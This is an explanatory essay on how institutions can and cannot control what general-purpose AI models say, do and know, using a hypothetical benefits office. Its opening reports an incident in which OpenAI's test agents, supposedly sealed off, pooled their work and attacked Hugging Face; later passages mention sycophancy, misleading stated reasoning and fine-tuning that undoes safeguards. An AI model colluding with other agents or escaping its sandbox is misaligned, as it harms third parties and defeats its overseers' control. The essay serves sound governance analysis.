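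OpenAI meant its agents to have some of these abilities, since it was testing how well they could attack software, but it had not planned for hundreds of them to pool their work. A test of a single agent would have had little chance of revealing this behaviour, which required other agents. Goemans and colleagues had warned a month earlier that nobody can assess collusion between agents by evaluating a model in isolation.

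Nobody has yet established where the behaviour came from. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants such investigations to answer, including whether the misbehaviour arose suddenly and whether it was encouraged by particular runs of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful results. The incident is strong evidence that agents can do things their developer didn't intend, but weak evidence about sudden jumps, because OpenAI may have been rewarding smaller versions of the same behaviour for months without noticing.

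### Abilities that lagged behind

Other abilities have arrived more slowly than test scores would suggest. AISI reports that frontier models have far surpassed people with PhDs at answering biology questions, on which the human experts scored 38 percent. But it adds that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the help a PhD researcher can give in a laboratory, where someone who knows the right procedure can still contaminate a sample.

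The evidence on what novices can do with a model's help is mixed. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, compared with using the internet alone. But a randomised trial published in 2026, in which novices did the laboratory work themselves, found no clear advantage for those with AI. The trial is a better test of the ability people worry about, because writing a protocol is only part of the work. However, it used models from mid-2025, so it can't rule out an advantage with current models.

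A finding that a model lacks an ability can quickly become outdated. When AISI first evaluated Mythos Preview, the model could not complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The newer version that Help Net Security describes completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

### Commitments that list abilities in advance

Rules for new technologies usually start from a list of expected uses. CeSIA's *Governance Foundations*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, gives the example of medicines, which regulators approve for particular uses based on clinical trials. This approach depends on predicting how people will use the technology. CeSIA argues that such predictions fail for general-purpose models, because their abilities can surprise their developers and users keep finding new ones after release.

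Suppose the benefits office tries to make "we control what it says" more precise by publishing a statement that is accurate on the day it appears. The office lists what the assistant can do and which risks it has tested for, such as wrong amounts and biased sorting. It adds that the assistant cannot handle a claim from start to finish without a caseworker.

The statement about what the assistant cannot do will probably become false first. If handling a claim takes ten steps and the assistant gets each one right 80 percent of the time, it fails on nearly nine claims in ten, and no sensible manager would leave it unsupervised. At 95 percent per step, it succeeds on most claims. The supplier could make that improvement with a new model, or the office's staff could make it by adding a checking tool, without anyone having to edit the website.

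The list of risks has a different weakness because it can contain only what somebody thought of. For example, the assistant may be able to guess from the way a claimant writes that she has an illness she hasn't disclosed. Nobody at the office wanted this ability or tested for it, so it isn't on the list. If a caseworker asks the assistant whether a claimant seems unwell, it may well answer, and the office will have no error rate for that answer and no rule about what the caseworker may do with it.

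## Can an institution control what a general-purpose model says and does?

The benefits office's old tool could output only the names of five categories, so it could never have shown a caseworker a comment that a claimant seemed unwell. Nobody had to train it not to produce comments like that, or test whether it would.

An assistant that writes free text comes with no such guarantee. Even if it had only two reasonable choices for each word of a 200-word letter, there would be 2^200 possible letters, a number with 61 digits. Nobody can check them all beforehand, so the office can only try to make bad letters rare. Actions are even harder to control, because a caseworker can read a draft letter before it goes out, but an assistant with access to the payments system could cut someone's benefit before anybody has looked at the change.

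Institutions therefore rely on several layers of control. The model's developer writes down how the model should behave and trains it to behave that way. The institution adds instructions, restrictions and human review, and either of them can add filters.

### The written specification and the training behind it

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. Anthropic's equivalent is Claude's constitution. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the Spec's central idea, the "chain of command", which gives every rule and instruction a level of authority. When two conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. Some rules hold whatever anyone asks, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. Below them come instructions from "developers", OpenAI's word for those who build applications on its models, which here means the office.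 Users' instructions rank lower, so a caseworker can't overrule the office. The Spec also contains defaults, which apply until someone with enough authority asks for something else.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI did this because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. That is a sensible response to abilities nobody planned, but a specification that relies more on values is harder to check, because it is easier to test whether a model answered in one sentence than whether it acted with care.

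The blogger thezvi compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in practice, with the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. But one difference matters to an office whose assistant can take actions. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that controlling and communicating side effects is now a "user-level" principle, which users can explicitly override. A caseworker could tell the assistant to stop mentioning the side effects of its changes, unless the office had forbidden this in its own instructions.

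OpenAI also admitted that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec, as CNA reported, and said it was exploring new training methods. OpenAI had explained in March that it usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. An institution that copies a sentence from the Spec into its own public promises may therefore be promising behaviour that OpenAI has planned but not yet achieved.

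OpenAI gives four reasons why training doesn't fully make a model's behavior match the Spec. Training can lag behind changes to the document. It can also accidentally teach the wrong behavior, as when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to the Spec. No training process can cover every situation. Finally, a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. For example, a model trained not to diagnose people who describe their symptoms might learn only to avoid diagnosing the person it is talking to, and then offer a diagnosis when a caseworker asks about a claimant.

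OpenAI can fix a lag by retraining the model. The last two problems will remain with any model that people use for tasks its developer didn't foresee.

### How closely models follow their specifications

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how well OpenAI's models followed the version of the Spec in force in March. They used 596 short test conversations covering 225 of its clauses, and another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the responses. In one conversation, the developer tells the model that it is "HaikuBot" and must always reply with a single haiku, but the user asks for three haikus to choose from. The model passes only if it replies with a single haiku, because the developer outranks the user.

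GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. The margin of error on the last two figures is between two and three percentage points, so those models may be equally good. Guo and Wolfe chose the tests to cover the document, not to match what people usually ask, so the 87 percent score doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 Thinking breaks the rules in one conversation out of eight. They warn readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously. They also left out images, tool use and trick questions, so the scores are weak evidence about an assistant that can change payments.

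Each clause also gets only two or three tests, since 596 tests cover 225 clauses. A model that complied with a clause 37 percent of the time would pass three tests in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). A perfect score on one clause is therefore weak evidence that the model will keep to it.

Researchers outside the companies have run similar audits. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers. For each of the three developers with published rules, one of the developer's models judged its own responses, on the view that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules by its developer's standards. Anthropic's model scored 82 percent, OpenAI's 76 percent and Google's 64 percent. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores don't describe current ones. Google's score was already doubtful, because the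 rules came from an older research system called Sparrow and nobody outside Google knows whether they still apply.

Their finding about wording has lasted better. One clause in OpenAI's Spec required the model to try to prevent imminent harm but to give only generic advice and a disclaimer. When a test described an emergency, several models explained how to perform CPR. The judges marked them down because the instructions were too specific, even though CPR was the best way to prevent the harm. An institution that writes "our assistant never gives medical advice" could have the same problem.

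*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that this kind of problem is common where values conflict. It compared five OpenAI models on scenarios that forced a choice between two values. All five models broke the Spec 4.6 times as often in scenarios where they disagreed strongly as in randomly chosen ones. If the Spec had been clear, at least one of five very different answers should usually have complied. The models judging compliance also disagreed with each other, often because they interpreted the same principle differently. More training can't fix this, because the trainers would first have to decide what the principle means.

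Newer models probably do better. In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says the model scores particularly high on adherence to Claude's constitution. But the score comes from Anthropic's own automated audit. Chan, a researcher at the institute GovAI, points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that such audits can miss a lot. People may not notice that a model has manipulated them, and evaluations can miss what happens in extremely long conversations. Chan wants developers to report results for every behaviour in their specifications, both before and after release. He also warns that developers under pressure to show high scores might respond by making their specifications vaguer.

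### Instructions and filters

The office's own control starts with the system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before each conversation. The office might tell the assistant to discuss only benefits, take amounts from the case file, and never comment on a claimant's health unless the file records it. The office can also supply relevant documents with each question, which is called retrieval.

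Chan suggests that specifications written by deployers could be more useful to the public than those written by developers. OpenAI and Anthropic serve many kinds of users, so they are unlikely to specify how an assistant should answer a question about housing law. A benefits office that deploys the assistant knows what a good answer looks like and has a reason to care whether the assistant gives one.

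Instructions are quick to write, but nothing forces the model to follow them. The model processes them as text, like the rest of the conversation, and usually complies. Someone can also change the instructions. In July 2025, an unauthorised change to the system prompt led xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make frequent antisemitic comments. An office that relies on its system prompt therefore needs to control who can edit it and keep a record of every version.

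Filters are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs. Both the supplier and the office can run them. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes an extra measure, applied outside the model, to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users. A filter like this can work even when the model's training fails.

But filters miss some harmful replies and block some harmless ones. Suppose that 1,000 of a million replies are harmful, and the filter catches 95 percent of those while blocking 0.5 percent of the harmless ones. It stops 950 harmful replies and lets 50 through. It also blocks about 5,000 harmless replies, or roughly five for every harmful one it stops. If the office makes the filter stricter, more claimants will get no answer to an ordinary question.

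Filters also catch some kinds of harm much better than others. Graphic content can usually be recognised from the words or the picture. But if a letter gives the deadline for an appeal as 14 March when the correct date is 24 March, a filter can't detect the error without access to the claimant's file.

### Restricted formats and limits on tools

The office can get back some of the old guarantee by rejecting most of the model's possible outputs. When the model sorts claims, the office can use ordinary software that accepts only the five category names. The assistant may still choose the wrong category, but the software will block any remark about someone's health.

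The office could handle letters in a similar way, by writing a template and having its own database fill in the name, the amount and the deadline. Suppose the database supplies seven of a letter's ten facts correctly and the assistant has to supply the other three. If the assistant gets each fact right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, then 86 percent of the letters will be fully correct (0.95^3), compared with 60 percent if it supplied all ten (0.95^10). But the letters can no longer address unusual cases that the template doesn't cover.

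Relins and Birks would still count the assistant as a general-purpose system. They argue that a tool built on a general-purpose model should count as general-purpose, however narrow its packaging, because it inherits the model's learned biases. They are right about the biases, but when the output is one of five categories, the office can measure error rates, overall and by group, as it could with the old tool. One important difference from the old tool is that the supplier may change the assistant's underlying model.

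The office can limit the assistant's actions by choosing which systems it can reach, just as it can limit the assistant's text by restricting the format. If the assistant can read payment records but not change them, it can't raise anyone's benefit, however strongly it is inclined to help. This is the office's strongest control, provided that the restriction is built into the payments system and not merely stated in the prompt. It can still fail if the surrounding software has a security flaw. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be in sealed environments when they attacked Hugging Face.

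The limits become less reliable once an assistant has permission to make changes. The office could cap changes at £50, allow no more than twenty an hour and block certain accounts. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) explains in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* that rules like these apply only to the form of a request, such as which tool the agent is using and with what values. A £45 increase for someone whose rent hasn't changed could pass these rules, and only someone who knows the rent could spot the mistake.

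### Requiring outside evidence before an action

Salfeld-Nebgen's proposal, institutional attestation, copies how institutions already deal with powerful people. For example, before a patient can get a controlled drug, other parties have to confirm that the doctor is licensed, that the patient's record exists and that the drug won't interact dangerously with another, but nobody monitors the doctor's thoughts while she decides on the prescription.

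Suppose the benefits office's assistant wants to raise a housing payment from £515 to £560. Under this system it has no power to make the change. It would go through four steps:

1. The assistant declares the change it wants to a central program, the hub. The hub replies with a random identifier for this request and a list of the evidence it needs.
2. The assistant asks independent services for that evidence. The tenancy register might confirm the new rent, and an identity service might confirm who the claimant is. Each service signs its answer with its own cryptographic key and includes the identifier and an expiry time.
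3. The hub checks that the signatures are genuine, that the identifiers match, that nothing has expired and that nothing is missing. It then applies a fixed rule, such as "the payment may not exceed the confirmed rent". If any check fails, it refuses.
4. If everything passes, the hub makes the change itself or gives the assistant a narrow permission to do so. It records the decision and the evidence in a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

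The assistant can't forge the register's response because it doesn't have the register's key, and it can't reuse evidence from another claim because the identifier would be wrong. These protections don't depend on the model behaving well or on anyone understanding how it works, so the payment rule still applies if a new version has an ability nobody planned.

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several weaknesses. A signature proves who gave the answer but not that the answer is true, so a mistake in the tenancy register leads to a wrong payment. An agent could also pursue a harmful goal through a series of individually permitted steps. Somebody has to write the right rule and decide which actions need evidence, and collecting that evidence takes time and money. The system is a proof of concept, illustrated with examples from prescribing and software deployment, so its costs in a busy office are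 unknown.

Attestation also does little about what the assistant says. It covers only actions that somebody has designated in advance, and it works when an outside source can confirm the facts the action depends on. Suppose a claimant asks in a chat whether she should appeal, and the assistant wrongly tells her that she would lose. She gives up, the deadline passes, and she loses months of benefits. The hub could not have prevented this, because the assistant never used the payments system.

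The office could usefully treat sending a letter as a designated action and require the amount and deadline to match its records. But checking a letter against a register can't confirm that the letter is complete, or that its tone won't frighten someone out of appealing.

### How many tests does a promise need?

For most of what the assistant says, then, the office can't rule out failures and has to estimate how often they happen. Suppose it wants to promise that the assistant won't give claimants seriously wrong advice. It runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no failures.

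That sounds impressive, but it leaves room for many failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians usually look for the value of p at which the run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation of the 95 percent upper bound the rule of three. With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/3,000, or one in a thousand, so the office can't rule out 1,000 failures in a million conversations.

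If the office wants to promise at most 10 failures in a million, 3/n must equal 0.00001, which requires 300,000 tests without a failure. A single failure among them would raise the bound to about 16 in a million, and the office would need about 474,000 tests in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 10.

| Number of tests | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
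|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,000 per million | 1,580 per million |
| 30,000 | 100 per million | 158 per million |
| 300,000 | 10 per million | 16 per million |

These are upper bounds, so the true rate may be much lower. But the office can't show that it is, and a promise should rest on what the office can show.

The calculation also makes several assumptions that are difficult to satisfy. The tests have to resemble real conversations in the right proportions. If claimants with complicated family situations make up 5 percent of real users but 1 percent of the tests, the result will be too optimistic for them and probably overall. The tests also have to be independent, and a hundred rewordings of one question about rent are closer to one test than to a hundred.

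OpenAI has tried to make its tests more representative. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, had the new model write its own version of the last reply, and used software to label the results. This is much closer to real use than invented questions, though OpenAI cautions that the mix of conversations drifts over time. The earlier model also wrote all the replies before the last one, so the test doesn't measure how a conversation would have gone with the new model from the start.

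Someone also has to recognise every failure. A person spending two minutes on each of 300,000 conversations would need 10,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work, so the office would probably use another model as the grader. If that grader catches only 80 percent of failures, the office needs 375,000 tests with no detected failures to support the same promise, and it has to know the grader's detection rate.

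Finally, the system has to stay the same. A clean record applies only to a particular combination of model, instructions, filters and tools. When the supplier releases a new version, the count has to restart, because the new version may fail where the old one didn't, even if it behaves better on average. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most of its measures of alignment, including adherence to the constitution, but was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts.

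After a small update, the 300,000 good results from the old version still give some reason for optimism, and the office could begin by running the old tests again on the new version. But there is no accepted way to calculate how much of the old record carries over, and a developer's description of an update as small does not establish how much the model's behavior has changed. If the office handles 200,000 conversations a year, collecting 300,000 new results from real traffic would take a year and a half, and the model will probably change again before then.

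### Can people check what the assistant produces?

The usual answer is that a person will review the output. Governments and companies often call this keeping a "human in the loop". It worked well with the old tool because the caseworker could judge each category using information about the claimant that the tool didn't have.

Relins and Birks argue that this arrangement fails when the assistant does the caseworker's own thinking. Suppose it reads an 80-page case file and writes a one-page summary. To check the summary, the caseworker has to know what it should contain, which means reading the file herself. The assistant then saves her very little time. Relins and Birks conclude that an institution can't have both the full savings from automation and meaningful human oversight of the same work.

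They add that the summary will be fluent and sound well reasoned, which makes it harder to doubt. The caseworker could ask the assistant to justify what it wrote, but studies they cite show that a model's stated reasons often don't reflect what produced its answer. A persuasive explanation can therefore make a review worse by giving the caseworker a reason to stop checking.

This is a serious objection to the way many institutions use human review, but it proves less than Relins and Birks claim. Checking work often takes less time than doing it. If the summary gives a page number for each statement, the caseworker can look up ten statements in perhaps ten minutes, while reading the whole file might take two hours. She would catch an invented diagnosis or a wrong date. She also relies on the file rather than the assistant's account of its reasoning, which mostly avoids the problem with explanations.

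Checking a summary's statements against the file does not reveal omissions. If page 63 records that the claimant's son has moved out, and the summary doesn't mention him, every statement in the summary can be correct and the decision still wrong. To find this kind of mistake, someone has to read the file, as Relins and Birks say.

But the office can check a random sample instead of every file. Suppose the assistant writes 10,000 summaries a month, and caseworkers redo 300 of them from scratch, chosen at random. They find serious mistakes in six, or 2 percent, so the true rate is probably between 0.7 and 4.3 percent. This takes 3 percent of the labour of reviewing everything, and the office can stop using the assistant for summaries if the rate is too high.

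The sample doesn't protect the people in the other 9,700 files. If the error rate there is also 2 percent, about 194 of those files have a seriously flawed summary that nobody has checked. The office can honestly promise to measure the assistant's errors and act on them, but not that a person has verified each summary, unless someone has done that reading.

The office can spend more effort on cases where mistakes do the most damage, such as those where a claimant might lose a home. Relins and Birks warn that this is harder than it looks, because the importance of a document depends on who uses it later. A routine summary of a phone call may not seem to need review until a manager relies on it to decide whether a child is at risk. The office would have to review the summary again then, as well as when the assistant writes it.

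### Who answers when the output is wrong?

Even a very low failure rate leaves some people with wrong answers, and they will want to know who is responsible. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Air Canada did not allow applications after travel, as another page of its website stated, and it refused Moffatt a refund.

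Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer named Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or from a chatbot, and that customers had no reason to know that one was more reliable than the other. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

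The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of software the chatbot was. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the software, so it applies equally to an assistant built on another company's frontier model. An institution should expect to answer for what its assistant tells the public, whether or not it has promised to. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) uses the ruling as a warning to financial firms, many of which seem unprepared. Of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI in their regulatory filings, only 24 reported a formal policy for governing it.

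The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. An institution with good tests, sensible restrictions and a record of acting on errors would have had a stronger defence, so these layers of control are worth having even though none is perfect.

In the EU, taking reasonable care will not always protect an institution from liability. A new Product Liability Directive, which treats software and AI systems as products, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In deciding whether a product was defective, courts can consider its ability to learn or gain new features after release. An organisation that develops a system for its own use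 can also count as a manufacturer, so a hospital or benefits office that builds an assistant on somebody else's model could be one.

Manufacturers can escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time made it impossible to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence in some cases. The defence matters for abilities nobody planned, but how courts will apply it to general-purpose models is an open question. A developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen a particular ability. A claimant could reply that everyone knows these models gain unexpected abilities, and that the developer should have looked harder.

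The directive also covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It excludes purely financial losses, so neither Moffatt nor a claimant who misses an appeal because of a wrong deadline could use it. Its recitals also exclude information as such from the meaning of "product". If a hospital's assistant recommends a dangerous dose and a patient follows the advice, the hospital may argue that the harm came from information, while the patient argues that it came from defective software. The patient seems to have the better argument, because the software generated the advice for her, but courts have not yet decided the question.

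EU law goes further and prohibits some outputs. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments to the AI Act add new bans, from 2 December 2026, on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and AI-generated intimate imagery of people who have not consented to it. The benefits office's assistant has no reason to produce pictures, so a similar office in the EU could leave image generation switched off. A company that sells a general image generator can't do that and has to rely on training and filters, both of which sometimes fail.

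## Can an institution limit what a model knows?

The benefits office's second promise was "we know what it draws on". With the old tool, that meant one file of past claims. The new assistant has four sources of knowledge. The largest is the supplier's training text, which nobody at the office has read. The assistant can also infer facts that no single training document states by combining hints from several. Claimants and caseworkers supply more facts in conversation, for example when someone pastes in a case file. Finally, the office can let the assistant look things up in official guidance or on the web.

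Each method of limiting what a model knows works on one of these sources and leaves others open.

| Method | Source it limits | What the model can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering text before training | Training text | Inferences from the remaining text, the conversation, anything it looks up |
| Unlearning | Training text, often only on the surface | The same, plus knowledge that later training brings back |
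| Training only on text from before a set date | Training text | Later facts that slipped in, the conversation, anything it looks up |
| Answering from approved documents | What it looks up | Everything it learned or can infer from training, and the conversation |

### Removing text before training

The most direct way to keep a fact out of a model is to remove it from the training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with fairly harmless biology that overlaps with knowledge about biological weapons. Their filter starts with a list of suspicious terms. EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, puts the number at about 6,000 in a shorter account, also titled *Deep Ignorance*. If a document contains at least two terms from the list, the filter either deletes it or passes it to a small model that decides whether to keep it. The strictest version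 skipped the second check and deleted about one document in twelve from the main stage of training. Even with the second check, filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation.

They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered text and one on the full text. In the harder of two biology tests, a model had to rate each possible answer without being shown the others. The models trained on filtered text did no better than chance on this test, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

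The filtering was also hard to undo. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to defeat safeguards that developers add after training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. An attacker with enough computing power could train for longer, but would need a lot of specialist text. The text used in this attack came from a project that cost over $200,000.

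Telling the model the missing facts is much easier. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and a filtered model answered them well when given the right abstract. Filtering doesn't stop a model from using facts it is given, so one with a search tool can look up what was removed. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's processing of harmful material and mostly prevented the model from using supplied facts. But no combination of defences stopped an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. O'Brien has since written that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models and that he worries companies are treating it as a robust solution.

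Anthropic's own experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, scored every training document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those above a threshold. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these dangers fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so filtering removed a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point lead over guessing. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. This is encouraging evidence that filtering can preserve other abilities, but results from a model that starts so close to guessing are weak evidence about frontier models.

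The accuracy of a supplier's filter does not show what knowledge its "filtered" model contains. Chen and colleagues first tested their filters on model-generated sample documents, and a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed best. When they added it as a second check on the real training text, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained with no filtering. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the samples.

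### Finer filters and removable knowledge

A document about farming may contain one dangerous paragraph, and deleting the whole document also removes the harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) instead filtered individual tokens, either hiding them from the model or leaving them visible but not training the model to predict them. The study used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to leave biology intact. Its models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

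Filtering worked better as the models grew. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. These models are small by current standards, but the trend is encouraging.

The benefits office might want a model without medical knowledge so that the assistant doesn't guess at claimants' illnesses. But that assistant would be of little use for the office's disability claims, because it couldn't make sense of a doctor's letter. Most knowledge that an institution might want to remove also has some legitimate use.

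A developer could get around the problem by training the model so that part of its knowledge can be removed later. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method called GRAM, developed with the company AE Studio. It adds a separate group of artificial neurons for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, only the virology group can change, so most of what the model learns about the subject ends up there. The developer can then delete that group from the public version and keep it in the version for a vetted laboratory. With four subjects, each kept or deleted, a single training run yields 2^4 = 16 versions of the model.

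In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, GRAM worked about as well as filtering. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did useful or harmful tasks. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too closely tied to ordinary science to separate. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

The developer has to apply all of these methods. The office can't filter text that its supplier trained on a year ago, and it may struggle to find out what the supplier did. OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model. But Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that the big developers "don't really tell you anything" about the details, partly because of trade secrets and copyright risks.

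### Inferring what the filter removed

A filter can delete every sentence that states a fact and still leave enough hints to work it out. To test whether models can do this, *Connecting the Dots* (2024) gave five real cities made-up names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements about each. Most of the statements gave the city's distance from a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. One distance puts the unknown city on a large circle around the known one. A second leaves at most two points where the circles cross, and a third usually settles which is right.

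No training statement gave the real name of City 50337 or described the city. Yet when asked, the model could often say, without writing out any reasoning, that it was Paris, which country it was in, and what people eat there. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when given up to 200 of the same statements in the conversation instead, so it had probably worked out the answer during training. In another test, a model trained only on the results of single coin flips could say how biased the coin was.

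In 2024, models were unreliable at combining facts from training into new knowledge, especially when the models were small or the facts complicated. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) argued that models are poor at this, although they easily combine the same facts when these are in the conversation. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found that GPT-4o could use facts it had learned about fictitious chatbots to infer which of them had produced some sample replies, but the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this. Models can also generalise from training in ways that are harder to foresee. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a study in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century bird names began to behave in general as if it were living then.

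It is unclear how far this undermines filtering. The experiments supplied thousands of clean hints about one hidden fact, and a filtered training set would rarely contain so many hints or such clean ones. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had plenty of ordinary biology to reason from but did not work out what the filter had removed. But those models were small, and comparisons of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o suggest that stronger models infer more. A developer that filters its data needs to test each new model for the missing knowledge, because a stronger model may be able to infer it from data that passed the same filter.

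### Unlearning

Filtering the training text can't remove anything from a model that has already been trained. Suppose a claimant finds old blog posts about her illness in the supplier's training text and asks for them to be taken out. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand, in many cases, that an organisation delete their personal data. Since about 2016, researchers have looked for ways to apply this to trained models, and they call it "unlearning".

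*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two meanings of "unlearning": removal, after which the claimant's posts no longer affect the model's parameters, and suppression, which makes the model less likely to repeat what the posts said. A company can delete a row from a database, but no row in a model contains the posts, because training adjusted a huge number of parameters slightly in response to each one. The sure way to remove the posts is to train a new model without them. This is often too expensive for models of today's size, so most methods that developers call unlearning are forms of suppression.

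Even full retraining might not give the claimant what she wants. Bogen and colleagues describe a person whose records have been removed from the training data, while records of many similar people remain. Given her age and address, the retrained model may still correctly infer something about her health from the other people's records. The caseworker who asks whether a claimant seems unwell relies on the same kind of inference. A claimant's deletion request cannot prevent it, because the inference does not depend on her own records being in the training data.

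The same thing happens with pictures. CommonCanvas, an image model, could draw Mickey Mouse even though its training data had no copyrighted images of him, only personal photographs in which he happened to appear. A developer could also remove those photographs, then pictures of Halloween costumes and other cartoon mice, but each step takes out more material that nobody objected to. An output filter has to recognise Mickey Mouse to block pictures of him, so the system as a whole still contains the information.

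Newer tests suggest that suppression is also easy to reverse. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models to restore the missing medical knowledge, token filtering was ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method. In Anthropic's GRAM tests, an unlearning technique only suppressed the knowledge, and a little fine-tuning restored it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biological weapons. The filtered models still lacked knowledge of such weapons afterwards, but circuit breaking, which had suppressed that knowledge in an unfiltered model, quickly stopped working. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own discharge letters could therefore undo the supplier's safeguard by accident. The hospital should repeat the supplier's tests after fine-tuning, and the supplier should tell it which safeguards may fail if the model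 is retrained.

Unlearning can still be worth doing. If a model often outputs a private person's phone number, making that rare is an improvement. The supplier could truthfully tell that person that it has made the number less likely to appear, but not that it has removed the number from the model.

### Models that stop at a date

One of the simplest promises anyone could make about a model's knowledge is that it includes nothing that happened after 1913. Researchers want models with this kind of limit because they can't fairly test a modern model's ability to predict the First World War. They also want them for finance, where a model that seems to forecast a recession may be repeating information from its training data.

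Telling an ordinary model to ignore later events doesn't work well. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Lopez-Lira and others in which models recalled economic figures from their training even when told to respect an earlier cutoff date. Removing the test questions from the training text doesn't help either. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that anything written after the cutoff may reflect how things turned out. A 2024 article about unemployment can reveal whether there was a recession in 2023 without mentioning a forecast.

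In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, from scratch on text published between 1700 and 1913. The text came to about 54 billion tokens, nearly all from books in Harvard's library collections. The researchers had to remove library stamps, web addresses and notes that modern editors had added. They also couldn't use ordinary chat data to teach the model to answer questions, because a modern assistant's replies would contain modern ideas. Instead, they allowed a sample answer only if its words came from an old source passage, apart from a short list of common words such as "the".

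To look for leaks, they collected 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how much each description surprised the model. The measure is bits per byte:

surprise = total loss ÷ (ln 2 × length in bytes)

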